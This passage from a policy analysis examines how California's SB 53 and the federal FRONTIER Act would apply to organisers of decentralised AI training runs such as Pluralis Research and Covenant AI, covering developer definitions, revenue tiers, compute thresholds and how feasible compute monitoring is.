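Under all these laws, someone has to carry out the duties. California's law applies to a "frontier developer", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a person who has trained, or "initiated the training" of, a frontier model. "Initiated the training" fits Pluralis Research and Covenant AI well. Each planned a run, set its rules and released the result, so each would be the obvious developer if its model were large enough.

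The rest of the definition, which refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", fits open networks less well. Someone who lends one graphics card clearly doesn't use 10^26 operations, so these duties shouldn't apply to ordinary contributors. But an organiser who owns none of the machines could argue that the contributors used the computing power. A court might reply that the organiser used it through them, and the words "intends to use" support that reading. Pluralis Research would have had a weaker case than most organisers, because it supplied more than half of its run's capacity.

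The July version of the federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), avoids most of this problem by defining a developer as an entity that trained a large enough model or initiated its training, regardless of whose computing power it used. Neither wording settles what happens if an organiser starts a run and then leaves it to the participants.

A developer's duties also depend on its revenue. In California, the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text gives every frontier developer some duties, although CSIS describes the whole law as limited to these larger companies. A small company that organised a run above 10^26 would have to publish a report on the model when releasing it and report serious safety incidents. The July FRONTIER Act has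 a similar structure. Its next tier starts at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over three years, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An organiser using donated machines might never reach that tier.

California's legislators expected to revisit these limits. They wrote into the law that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and from 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. The agency must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is difficult with an open network.

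### How far the 2026 runs change the policy debate

Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects limit which models governments can regulate through large data centres. Rules enforced that way can't reliably reach a model that an open network can train. The argument assumes that the bandwidth problem can be solved, and both 2026 runs support this. But neither run exceeded Epoch AI's upper estimate for earlier runs, so they didn't raise the limit on what open networks can train. For now, open networks undermine data-centre rules aimed at models like those of 2023, but not rules that start at 10^25 FLOP.

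Servers with eight B200s are probably in commercial data centres, and Ansari considers it highly feasible to monitor computing through the billing records that cloud companies already keep. But a rule aimed only at customers who rent thousands of chips would miss someone who rents a single server to help train Covenant-72B.

Kryś and colleagues see a growing gap in governance. They worry that a network would be difficult to shut down. They also worry that developers could divide a run among cloud companies to stay below reporting limits, and they want those companies to share information. Their concern rests partly on the field's momentum. They estimate that its start-ups had raised about $145 million and aimed to train models on the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. Covenant-72B, released three months after that date, was on par with a 2023 model. Prime Intellect carried out its next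 large reinforcement learning run, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised cluster.

They also expect the largest companies to keep their lead, and think government intervention may be unnecessary if open networks stay far behind and defences improve. They see benefits too, such as a less concentrated AI industry and training on private data that never leaves its owner's machines. The 2026 runs support their point about shutdown more than their fear of rapid proliferation. Some developers want to weaken the control that data centres make possible. Toth and Oprisa write that a decentralised training protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly", but their evidence so far comes from very small models.

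Transformer bases its more relaxed verdict on two arguments. The first comes from Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, who thought the internet was too slow and unreliable to train a frontier model on ordinary computers. The 2026 runs weaken this argument, because they kept working over the internet while participants came and went. The second is that few companies own enough chips, and nothing in 2026 has changed that. The verdict therefore still holds for pre-training at the frontier, though more because of the number of chips needed than because of the network.

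The article made an exception for reinforcement learning, which needs less communication. That exception now looks more important than it did in 2025, as Cursor has already spread such training over several regions. California's law partly covers this case because it counts later reinforcement learning together with the original training. A network that improved an open-weight model already above 10^26 operations might therefore count as a frontier developer after doing very little computing itself. But the definition also refers to the computing power a developer has used, so the network's operators could argue that someone else used most of it.
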